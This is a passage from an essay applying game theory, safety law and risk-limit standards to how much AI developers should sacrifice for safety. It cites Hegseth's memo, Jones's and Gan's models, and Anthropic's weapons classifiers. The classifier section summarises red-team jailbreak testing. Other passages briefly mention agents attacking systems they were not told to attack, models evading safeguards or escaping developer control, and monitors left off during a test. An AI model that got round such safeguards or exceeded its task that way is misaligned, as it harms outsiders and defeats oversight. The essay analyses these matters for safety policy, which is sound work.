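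OpenAI's approach is stricter than Anthropic's in one important way, because it requires a rival to have released something, and a forecast that one might is not enough. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and safeguards could still end up very weak if each company in turn stayed only slightly safer than the last offender.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It therefore described them as recommendations to the industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Protecting one model from theft, for example, does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But a safeguard that stops a company's own agents from breaking into other people's computers protects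 the potential victims whatever other developers do.

### "Someone else will do it"

All three companies rely partly on the idea of marginal risk, which is sometimes sound. If anyone can already download a model that is just as good at finding software flaws, a developer that withholds its own deprives defenders of a tool and hardly hinders criminals.

Counting only marginal risk works badly when every developer does it. Suppose five companies are each about to release a model that criminals could use to attack hospitals. The yearly chance of a major attack is 1% if none of them releases and 10% if at least one does, because criminals need only one model. Each company assumes that the other four will release theirs, so it puts the risk at 10% whether it releases or not, and its own marginal risk at zero. All five release their models, and the risk rises by nine percentage points, none of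 which any company has counted.

Each company is right about what would change if it alone acted differently, but that does not settle who is responsible. If five people push a car off a cliff and any four could have done it, we would hold all five responsible, even though each can truthfully say that the car would have gone over without him.

The argument is also weaker when it relies on a prediction about what a competitor will release. No developer can undo the release of a model that people have already downloaded, but a future release is uncertain, and the company predicting it profits from believing the prediction. The competitor may also be hurrying because it expects that company to release a model. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But Amodei defends the company's place in the race by saying that its example strongly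 influences its competitors. If it does, some of the risks they pose are avoidable.

A stronger version of the excuse is that someone *worse* will do it. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more eager chemist will take the job and do more damage. Williams thought utilitarians would have to tell George to accept, and objected that they overlook how much a person's own actions matter to him. But even the utilitarian argument depends on George working less zealously than the other chemist would. Likewise, a developer that joins the AI race to be more careful than its rivals loses that justification if it then merely matches their safeguards.

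Anthropic does require itself to be open about this reasoning. The company's risk report normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, but the board and the Trust must approve it if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. When the industry-wide risk is high, the company must also explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make the excuse harder to use casually, but none of the people who approve the report represents the outsiders at risk.

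### The race in a table

Game theory can show why developers find it hard to be careful alone. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pay for safeguards. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits, in billions of dollars, and for the yearly risk of a disaster affecting outsiders.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A earns 3, B earns 3, risk 2% | A earns 0, B earns 4, risk 6% |
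| A does not pay | A earns 4, B earns 0, risk 6% | A earns 1, B earns 1, risk 10% |

A earns more by not paying, whether B pays (4 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so neither pays, and each earns 1 instead of the 3 each would have earned if both had paid. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

It may explain why companies call for a slowdown but do not slow down themselves. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes how the two companies called for a global slowdown in June, and in the same fortnight released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. In November, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A company in the position of A or B could sincerely want everyone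 to slow down while refusing to go first.

But in this table A has no excuse. The race makes giving up $1 billion unattractive, but doing so would still lower the risk to outsiders from 10% to 6%, even if B doesn't pay. Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise works only if A paying alone would raise the risk above 10%, perhaps to 12%, because the careless developer would take the lead.

Whether the risk would rise because a rival got ahead depends on the precaution. A year's pause might well let a rival take the lead. Running monitors during a test, which OpenAI failed to do in July, would hardly affect who leads. A developer therefore has to make the argument about rivals separately for each safeguard it wants to skip, and that argument will usually fail for cheap ones.

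Developers may also be able to change the payoffs. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and customers and so push others to match them. Suppose that when only one of A and B pays for safeguards, it wins over enough of the other's recruits and customers that each company earns 2. Each then does better by paying, whatever the other does, because it earns 3 instead of 2 if the other pays and 2 instead of 1 if the other doesn't.

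As evidence, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, though Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Recruiting pressure probably works best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap.

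The developers need some way to bind one another to expensive safeguards. Each could promise to pay for them if the other does, as in the second row of Anthropic's appendix. That would work if both made the promise and could check that the other was keeping it, but not if each only waited for the other. A law that applied to both would be more reliable, and Amodei has proposed legislation that would let a federal body decide when developers must pause training. Under Heath's rule, a developer that blames its rivals for its own lack of care should at least support rules that would restrain them all. If it lobbies against such rules, it helps preserve the situation it uses as an excuse.

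### Is a careful developer's lead a safety asset?

Luban rejects the argument that soldiers' lives count for more because soldiers are military assets. He calls this double counting, because anyone who argues this way counts a soldier once as a human being and again as something useful to the army, but counts a civilian only once, even though she may be a surgeon or have four children who depend on her.

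Developers sometimes make a similar claim about their position in the market. Amodei writes that the leading company can pull the others upwards "with more force", so a safeguard that makes his company lose its lead might make everyone less safe. Luban's reply applies to part of this argument. A developer may count the wider good that its own lead does but treat an outsider only as a possible victim. Hugging Face, for example, provides models and data that many researchers use, so its lost working hours also harmed other people. A developer can also count the same money twice, first as lost revenue and then as the lead that revenue would have bought.

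In another respect, the reply doesn't fit. A soldier's life has value whether or not he is useful, so counting his usefulness as well gives him an advantage over other people. A company's lead matters only because of what it does for people, and there is nothing wrong with counting that once. The developer just has to show that its lead makes people safer.

The evidence is mixed. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz replies that racing for the lead makes others race too, which isn't worth it if even the leader's safeguards are inadequate. A company that refuses every costly precaution because it might lose its lead is no longer using that lead to protect anyone. A lead is most useful to outsiders if the developer is willing to use up its lead making its systems safer, as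 Bostrom recommends and as Anthropic promises in the first row of its appendix.

Luban also says governments may not count their public's dislike of casualties as a military advantage. A developer that says its investors would leave if it paid for a safeguard is making the same kind of argument. If we accepted it, the companies with the least patient investors could impose the most risk. The argument also seems exaggerated in Anthropic's case. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand in October, though it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. And unlike an army, which can't choose its public, a developer can choose its investors and, if it expects to make sacrifices for safety, tell them so before they invest.

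A real threat to the company's survival could help the developer's case, but for the sake of outsiders and not because investors dislike losing money. Outsiders might be worse off if a careful developer ran out of money and a careless one took its customers. Civilians in an enemy city, by contrast, usually gain nothing when the attacking army keeps its support at home.

### National security

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo called *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's new name for the Defense Department). He told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect *alignment*, where AI systems do not reliably do what people intend. He also wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release.

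The national security argument is serious. A hostile state with better AI might shut down power stations or win a war. The people the United States protects could therefore be expected beneficiaries of an American lead in McMahan's strict sense, because they would gain safety rather than money.

Even so, the memo does little to excuse a developer. Hegseth was deciding how fast the armed forces should adopt AI, not what companies may do to third parties. McMahan accepts that soldiers may need their government's authorisation to go to war permissibly, but he thinks the government only passes on a permission that exists for other reasons, such as the justice of the war. Likewise, a government's wish for faster progress doesn't make a reckless test permissible. The 30-day target doesn't put much pressure on safety testing either, since the 30 days begin only when the developer releases the model.

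A general ranking of the dangers of delay and imperfect alignment also can't settle which precautions to take, because both vary widely in severity. A two-week delay and a five-year delay would affect national security very differently. Imperfect alignment might mean a badly worded summary or an agent that attacks systems nobody told it to attack. In a military network, an agent like that would itself threaten national security.

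Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, yet he also wants American companies to slow down. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei reasons that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If he is right, competition with China doesn't excuse a developer from precautions it could take without losing the American lead. If China's government ranked the two dangers as Hegseth does, both countries would be in the position of A and B, each taking risks because it expected the other to.

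Even where national security requires speed, it doesn't follow that outsiders should bear the risk. The government could pay for the extra monitoring or computing that would let a developer work both quickly and safely, which would put the cost on the taxpayers who benefit. McMahan's point about citizens and foreigners applies here too. If Americans would not accept a certain risk for their own security, their government may not impose it on people in other countries. A hospital patient in Kenya could be harmed by an American model that escapes its developer's control, and she is a bystander unless American power also makes her safer.

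## How much capability, revenue or time must a developer give up?

A developer with no excuse for refusing to sacrifice capability, revenue or time still needs to know how much is enough. It can nearly always make a model a little safer by removing another function or testing for another month, but if it always did so, it would never release anything. Governments have faced the same problem with mines, factories and power stations, and safety law contains four different answers.

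### Four standards of precaution

*Cost-benefit analysis* requires a precaution only if it prevents more harm than it costs. Lawyers often express this as the *Hand formula*, after the American judge Learned Hand. In 1947 he had to decide whether a company should have kept someone on board a barge, which broke loose in New York harbour and sank. On his test, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which:

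*B < P × L*

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P is how much the probability falls. Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, rejects this standard but presents the argument for it in its most attractive form. On this argument, a reasonable person acts as she would if she bore the costs and benefits of the precaution herself. A developer that owned every hospital its model might damage would spend $1 million to prevent $2 million of damage, and it should therefore do the same when the hospitals belong to strangers.

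*Gross disproportion* is a stricter test. A company must take a precaution unless the burden of doing so far outweighs the benefit. British safety law takes this test from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case in which Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, a trade press article, points out that the case was a personal-injury claim and predates the main safety statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. But the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, still relies on the case.

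Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for deciding when the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors start from a cost-to-benefit ratio of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. A company that creates a high risk to the public might therefore have to spend up to $10 million to prevent $1 million of expected harm.

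Under the *feasibility* standard, a company must reduce any significant risk as far as it can without threatening the survival of the activity. Its main defender, the American legal scholar Gregory Keating, points out in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) that several American statutes already use the standard, including the one on workplace safety.

A *fixed safe level* limits risk without regard to cost. American law on pesticide residues in food requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", with an extra safety margin for infants and children. Part of the Clean Air Act aims to bring the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person below one in a million. A developer held to such a standard could not release a model that fell short of it, however useful the model was.

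Keating, who defends both safe levels and feasibility, says that a safe level normally allows the least risk and cost-benefit analysis allows the most. But feasibility can allow more risk than cost-benefit analysis when an industry is poor and dangerous. Suppose an industry earns $1 billion a year, its accidents cost outsiders $5 billion, and it could prevent them all for $2 billion. Cost-benefit analysis requires the precaution, even though the industry would have to close. The feasibility standard requires only the precautions the industry can afford, so it can stay open.

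### What counts as affordable?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, generally considers a rule economically feasible if complying costs an industry less than 1% of its revenue, because changes in rents, fuel prices and taxes often affect costs by that much anyway. In one case that Keating describes, the cost was also below 10% of profits. OSHA looks more closely when the cost is higher. It decided that one proposed limit on exposure to a toxic substance might make electroplating unprofitable, because complying would have taken 65% of the industry's profits, though only 2.7% of its revenue.

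These markers would fit some AI companies badly. A company that deliberately loses money to grow has no profits to take 10% of, yet it may have billions of dollars from investors. For such a company, it would make more sense to measure the precaution's cost as a share of total spending.

OSHA also considers whether an industry as a whole can survive a rule, not whether each company can. American courts have accepted that a rule may bankrupt an employer that lagged behind the others on safety. By that standard, a careless AI developer could not object that catching up would bankrupt it. But OSHA's rules bind every company in an industry, so all of them can raise their prices. A developer that takes an expensive precaution alone can afford less than it could under a common rule.

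A safeguard can be legally feasible before anyone has achieved it. One American court upheld a limit on coke-oven emissions although the cleanest modern oven met it only a third of the time. The court asked what the industry could do if it tried as hard as possible. Anthropic has argued that a single company can't yet reach the highest level of protection against model theft. Under the court's test, the shortfall would be a reason to pay for developing that protection, and an excuse only if a determined effort seemed unlikely to succeed.

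### Should costs and benefits count equally?

Keating's main objection to cost-benefit analysis is that it treats a decision affecting many people as if it affected only one. A person may reasonably give up a limb to save her own life, because she both suffers the harm and gets the benefit. When a company saves money and a stranger loses a limb, no one has accepted the harm in return for the benefit. Philosophers call this the *separateness of persons*.

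He also argues that harms and benefits of equal monetary value may not matter equally. Death, disease and disability take away abilities people need for almost everything they do, and few benefits add as much to a person's life as these harms remove. On this view, an investor's smaller return matters less than a patient's loss of sight, even if both losses have the same monetary value.

Keating reports that two law professors, Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, take the opposite view and think nobody has found a defensible theory behind feasibility. One reason to agree with them is that feasibility makes the duty depend on wealth. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models, but one earns $50 billion a year and the other $500 million. If each had to spend 1% of its revenue, the first would pay $500 million and the second $5 million for the same reduction in risk. The first company's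 money might also save many more lives if it were spent on hospitals.

The standard is less absurd because it applies only to *significant* risks. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, the US Supreme Court held that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, just as most people consider driving safe enough. Regulators therefore can't make an industry spend heavily to reduce a trivial risk. But once a risk counts as significant, whether a precaution is required doesn't depend on how many lives it would save.

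Keating gives good reasons to weigh harm to outsiders more heavily than the developer's costs, but they don't show that the size of the benefit is irrelevant until the industry is about to collapse. Gross disproportion gives harm extra weight and still compares it with the cost, so it seems a better general standard for developers.

Requiring a developer to spend up to ten times the harm it expects to prevent also protects outsiders when the developer underestimates the danger. Suppose the true risk is three times what the developer believes. If it uses cost-benefit analysis, it will leave out many precautions that are worth their cost. Under the tenfold rule, it will still take all of them.

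### The British limits on risk

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* combines several of these standards by dividing risks into three bands. A company may not normally impose an *unacceptable* risk, whatever the benefits. It must keep reducing a *tolerable* risk until the cost of doing more becomes grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A *broadly acceptable* risk is so small that HSE would not usually ask for further precautions, though a company must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

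| Yearly risk of death to one person | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) explains where the upper limits came from. A risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of British workers, such as coalface miners or roof workers, ordinarily accepted. HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, or 1 in 10,000, which it noted was also the average yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident.

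The public's limit is stricter because workers know about the risks of their job, have some choice about taking them, and are paid. People who live near a plant can't choose whether to be exposed, and some, such as children, may be especially easy to harm. This reasoning resembles the view that soldiers should accept more danger than civilians, but it doesn't depend on a soldier's honour or oath. The outsiders an AI developer puts at risk are in the same position as the plant's neighbours.

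HSE calls these figures guidelines, and most industries do far better. In 1999–2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000. The limits can become stricter as technology improves. After an inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, HSE adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public near new nuclear stations, partly because builders could achieve it.

A limit on each person's risk may still allow a disaster if the danger is spread over enough people. HSE therefore separately limits the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this figure on the risks around the chemical plants on Canvey Island in the Thames, after Parliament had discussed those risks and ministers had judged them barely tolerable.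 HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different dangers, so it is at most a rough guide for AI.

### Why lives need a price

Luban's risk transfer ratio compares a risk to civilians with a risk to soldiers, which works because both groups could lose their lives. If outsiders may die and the developer may lose $30 million, the ratio is in deaths per dollar, and there is no reason to treat any particular value as the limit.

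Economists put a monetary value on reducing the risk of death using the *value of a statistical life*, which they base on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used about £1 million in 2001 and stressed that this was not the value of any real person's life or the right compensation for losing it.

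With a price, we can restate Luban's ratio for a company that leaves out a precaution:

*money version of the ratio = (expected deaths the precaution would prevent × value of a statistical life) ÷ cost of the precaution*

A developer must take a precaution if the ratio of its benefit to its cost is above one under cost-benefit analysis, or above one tenth under a gross disproportion test with a factor of ten.

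A woman who would pay $142 to avoid a risk has not agreed to let a company impose it on her to save $142. She might also pay less because she is poor, so a developer should use one figure for everyone. If it used a lower figure for people in poorer countries, it would owe them less care for the same danger.

Luban also argued that there is a limit to the danger a soldier must accept, whatever the ratio. The closest equivalent for a company is a limit at bankruptcy, which is roughly the limit under the feasibility standard.

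### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 2% chance of causing an incident that kills 100 outsiders. A safeguard that costs $30 million would lower the chance to 1%. Adding a delay that costs $300 million would lower it to 0.5%.

The safeguard reduces expected deaths from two to one, so it costs $30 million per expected death prevented. The delay prevents half an expected death, so it costs $600 million per expected death prevented. If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, the standards lead to different conclusions.

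| Standard | Highest cost per expected death | $30 million safeguard | $300 million delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | $14.2 million | Not required | Not required |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 2 | $28.4 million | Not required | Not required |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | $142 million | Required | Not required |
| Feasibility | No fixed figure | Required if affordable | Required if affordable |

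The choice of factor matters because the safeguard narrowly fails the test that HSE's inspectors use for low risks to the public, and the risk in this example doesn't look low. If we treat the release as one year of operation, a 2% chance of 100 deaths is a hundred times HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more. Even after both precautions, the chance would be 25 times that limit. A developer bound by the limit could not release the model until it found a much better safeguard.

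What the limits for individuals require depends on who is in danger. If the 100 victims could be any of 300 million people, each person has about a 1 in 150 million chance of dying, which is far below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. A regulator who looked only at individual risk might then decide that the risk isn't significant, and feasibility would require nothing. But if the victims would all come from the 10,000 patients of one hospital group, each patient has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying, which is twice the British limit for the public. The safeguard would bring that risk down to the limit.

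Suppose the model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people, and the delay would halve that chance. This prevents another 50 expected deaths, which brings the delay's cost down to about $5.9 million per expected death prevented, and even cost-benefit analysis then requires it. Cost-benefit analysis still doesn't require the much cheaper safeguard, unless the safeguard also makes the catastrophe less likely.

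Small changes in the estimate of this rare catastrophe can reverse the answer.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected deaths the delay prevents | Cost per expected death | Cost-benefit | Gross disproportion, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | $600 million | Not required | Not required |
| 1 in a million | 1 | $300 million | Not required | Not required |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.5 | $55 million | Not required | Required |
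| 1 in 10,000 | 50.5 | $5.9 million | Required | Required |

Cost-benefit analysis requires the delay once the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 24,000. With a factor of ten, the threshold falls to about 1 in 310,000. There is so little evidence to tell these probabilities apart that a developer could reach whichever answer it wanted by choosing an estimate that sounds reasonable.

### Jones on what society should spend

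In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least that large, a similar sacrifice may be worthwhile.

His rough calculation uses a value of $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. But society should pay that much only for a measure that removes the whole risk, so the amount also depends on how well the spending works.

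In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a period of some years. The best share *s* of income to spend satisfies:

*s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of remaining life*

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 times a year's consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

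Jones's main estimate is much higher because he assumes that spending works better. He assumes that the danger comes in ten years, that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. The estimate falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures give no weight to future generations. Including one future generation the size of today's population raises the main estimate to 29.5%.

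Because the assumptions are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%. Society should spend nothing when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. For example, with Jones's other assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending.

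These results make it hard to defend spending almost nothing, unless one is confident that safety work is useless or that the danger is tiny. They are much less helpful for working out any one developer's share. American GDP is about $85,000 per person for some 340 million people, so 1% of it is about $290 billion a year. No single developer could pay that, and Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. He also takes the development of AI as given, so his model leaves out the option of slowing down.

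Spending the optimal amount under cost-benefit analysis would still leave a large risk. In Jones's main case, it cuts the risk over ten years from 1% to 0.67%. Everyone alive would then face a risk of roughly 1 in 1,500 a year, which is nearly seven times the British limit for members of the public and more than HSE would allow a chemical plant to impose on its neighbours.

### Should the developer give up revenue or speed?

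A developer that decides to do more safety research can take the computing power from serving customers, which reduces revenue, or from research on making models more capable, which means slower progress. The economist Li Gan compares the two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models one AI company during an 18-month period in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts.

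At the start, the company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A regulator wants to make a catastrophic loss of human control less likely. It may not reduce service to customers by more than a fixed amount. It also may not delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months, because a rival might catch up.

Danger in the model has two parts. One builds up with each month the company spends at a given level of capability, and the other comes with each step to a higher level. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both. Slowing capability research gives this knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous stages, but it also means more months of exposure along the way. If *H* is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is:

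*P = 1 − e⁻ᴴ*

Gan sets this probability at 75% if the company changes nothing. The figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as a judgement rather than an estimate. Gan takes the effectiveness of safety research from the same scenario, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40%. Half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing power. Computing power has diminishing returns for the other half, so doubling the amount used for safety speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

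In the main case, customers can lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the period, or about two months' worth. This would let the company raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 14.8% throughout, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57.7%. For the same loss of service, the probability falls to 51% if the company starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and gradually reduces that share. This works better because early safety knowledge protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less while the models are still weak.

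| Service customers may lose | Steady safety share, customers give it up | Early safety work, customers give it up | Early safety work, capability research may also slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

These probabilities depend on the assumption that once the period ends, customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs. Customers therefore benefit from an earlier finish, so when the sacrifice is small, taking computing power from them causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research. If they could not use the freed power, they would lose less from delay, and capability research should give up some of its share even when the sacrifice is small. In the main case, the answer changes when customers can use less than 63.5% of the freed power.

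The answer also changes when a company already spends most of its computing power on research, because each percentage point taken from research then causes a shorter delay. According to Gan, a company should give up speed before revenue once its research share passes 64%. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On that figure, Anthropic should give up speed first. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so its true research share may be below 64%.

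Gan's results are more useful for choosing how to make a sacrifice than for deciding how large it should be. Gan chose the 11.5% limit as a policy setting, and it doesn't follow from any of the four standards. Even the largest sacrifice in the table leaves a 21% chance of catastrophe, which no fixed limit on risk would allow. If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, early safety work at the 11.5% limit still leaves about a 14% chance.

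A developer could sensibly commit a share of its computing power to safety before it knows which safety research will work or how productive it will be. Gan tested 13 assumptions about how safety research might work and looked for a single fixed division of computing power that would do reasonably well under all of them. In the ten cases where safety research did not also make models more capable, the fixed division was at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the best comparable choice made with full knowledge. The loss was larger, up to 5.9 points in the main case, when safety research also sped up capability, so a developer should watch for work that mainly makes its models more powerful.

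### Who makes the estimate, and who has to prove it?

A developer knows more than anyone else about its models, but it also gains from a low estimate of their danger. British law lets a company weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it, but requires the company to prove its result. Under the Edwards judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, defendants must show "a gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. If the evidence is inconclusive, they must take the precaution.

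HSE also tells companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially when they want to show that they need not do more. Companies may not rest their whole case on cost-benefit analysis or use it to undermine established good practice. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, for example, the machine must have one even if it runs only briefly. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs when it left its monitors off in the July test. By HSE's reasoning, a test being short would not excuse leaving out a safeguard that had become standard.

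American workplace law, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Since the benzene case, OSHA must show that a risk is significant before it can require anything. It doesn't need certainty, and one judge wrote that it can't let workers suffer while it waits for "the Godot of scientific certainty". This rule would work badly for AI if the regulator couldn't examine unreleased models, because a developer would then benefit from learning as little as possible about the dangers or from keeping what it knew to itself.

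The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. This statement doesn't specify who must supply the evidence, and people can still disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

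Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe also burdens them, because very small probabilities are hard to prove. Nuclear engineers calculate them by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. In HSE's simplified example, the main pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed, so the chance of both failing in the same year is 1 in 10 million. This calculation is valid only if nothing can disable both at once. HSE describes how the staff at Chernobyl removed one safety device after another to run an experiment, which no estimate based on separate failures would have predicted.

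AI developers have much less experience than nuclear engineers of how often their safeguards fail, and a model that can evade one safeguard may be able to evade the others. If a developer had to prove that the chance of killing a million people was below 1 in 100 million, it probably could never release a capable model. That might be right for a model that could plausibly cause such a disaster, but the burden of proof should be lighter for a model that could do less harm. HSE similarly plans more for the worst credible case the less it knows about a hazard and the harder the damage would be to reverse. For example, it may treat a chemical that is only suspected of causing cancer as a known carcinogen.

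HSE based its 1988 document on the principle that "the people who have to bear the risks", and not experts alone, should make the final judgement on whether a risk is tolerable, and that they are entitled to the best technical advice. For AI, the developer could estimate the risk and supply the evidence, an independent body could check the estimate, and elected institutions could set the limit on risk. Until such a body exists, a developer can at least publish its estimate and the reasons for it.

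A developer can also work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a precaution to become a duty, and then ask whether it can rule out a probability that high. In the invented example, a developer that applies a factor of ten should delay unless it has good evidence that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 310,000. This method doesn't work for extinction, because the threshold falls to about 1 in 2.5 billion and no evidence could rule out so small a chance. A fixed limit on risk is more useful there. Even HSE's limit for a single member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, is far below the extinction risks that many people in the AI industry consider realistic.

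## What costs have developers accepted, and which have fallen on others?

Safety law offers several standards for how much a developer ought to spend, and events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what developers do spend. Anthropic and OpenAI described a number of costly precautions in those years, though usually in announcements that also served as advertising. A company can profit from doing its duty, as a restaurant does when it keeps its kitchen clean, but a profitable precaution is weak evidence that the company accepts a duty, because a company that cared only about money would take it too. A *net cost* is better evidence. It is what the precaution costs minus whatever it brings back in sales, reputation or avoided lawsuits.

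### The price of a weapons filter

Anthropic uses *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into answering questions it should refuse. Anthropic pays for the extra computing power. Users lose out when a classifier blocks a harmless question, such as one from a chemistry student.

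*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that its system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal per 260 conversations.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that uses much less compute. A *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, runs on every conversation and adds almost no compute. It sends only suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

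This improvement is easy to overstate. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they measured a system of the older type themselves, it refused only 0.073%. The fortyfold saving in computing they advertise is relative to an experimental design that used half again as much computing as the older type. Compared with the older type, the saving is about 29-fold.

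| | Older type, as reported in 2025 | Older type, as measured in 2026 | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | 23.7% of the cost of running the model | Baseline | 3.5% of the baseline |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38% of conversations | 0.073% of queries | 0.05% of queries |
| Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Not comparable | 19 | 5 |

If the baseline system cost about as much as the one from 2025, the new classifiers add a little under 1% to the cost of running a model. The refusal figures include any correct refusals, so the share of people wrongly refused is probably somewhat lower.

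The last row comes from people whom Anthropic invited to attack the systems. A jailbreak counted as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the older type of system, but only one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. This is encouraging, but if the new system had been no better than the old one, testers of equal skill would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Four jailbreaks of the older type of system got detailed answers to all eight questions, and nobody found one that did so against the new system in some 1,700 hours of trying, which is stronger evidence of improvement. All the researchers worked at Anthropic, and tests like these cannot measure how many real attacks the classifiers prevented.

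In 2025 the safeguard added almost a quarter to the cost of running the product, which few businesses would accept without a reason. By 2026 the added cost was so small that avoiding a single scandal might repay it. A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive therefore has a good reason to fund research on making it cheaper.

### Keeping a model off the market

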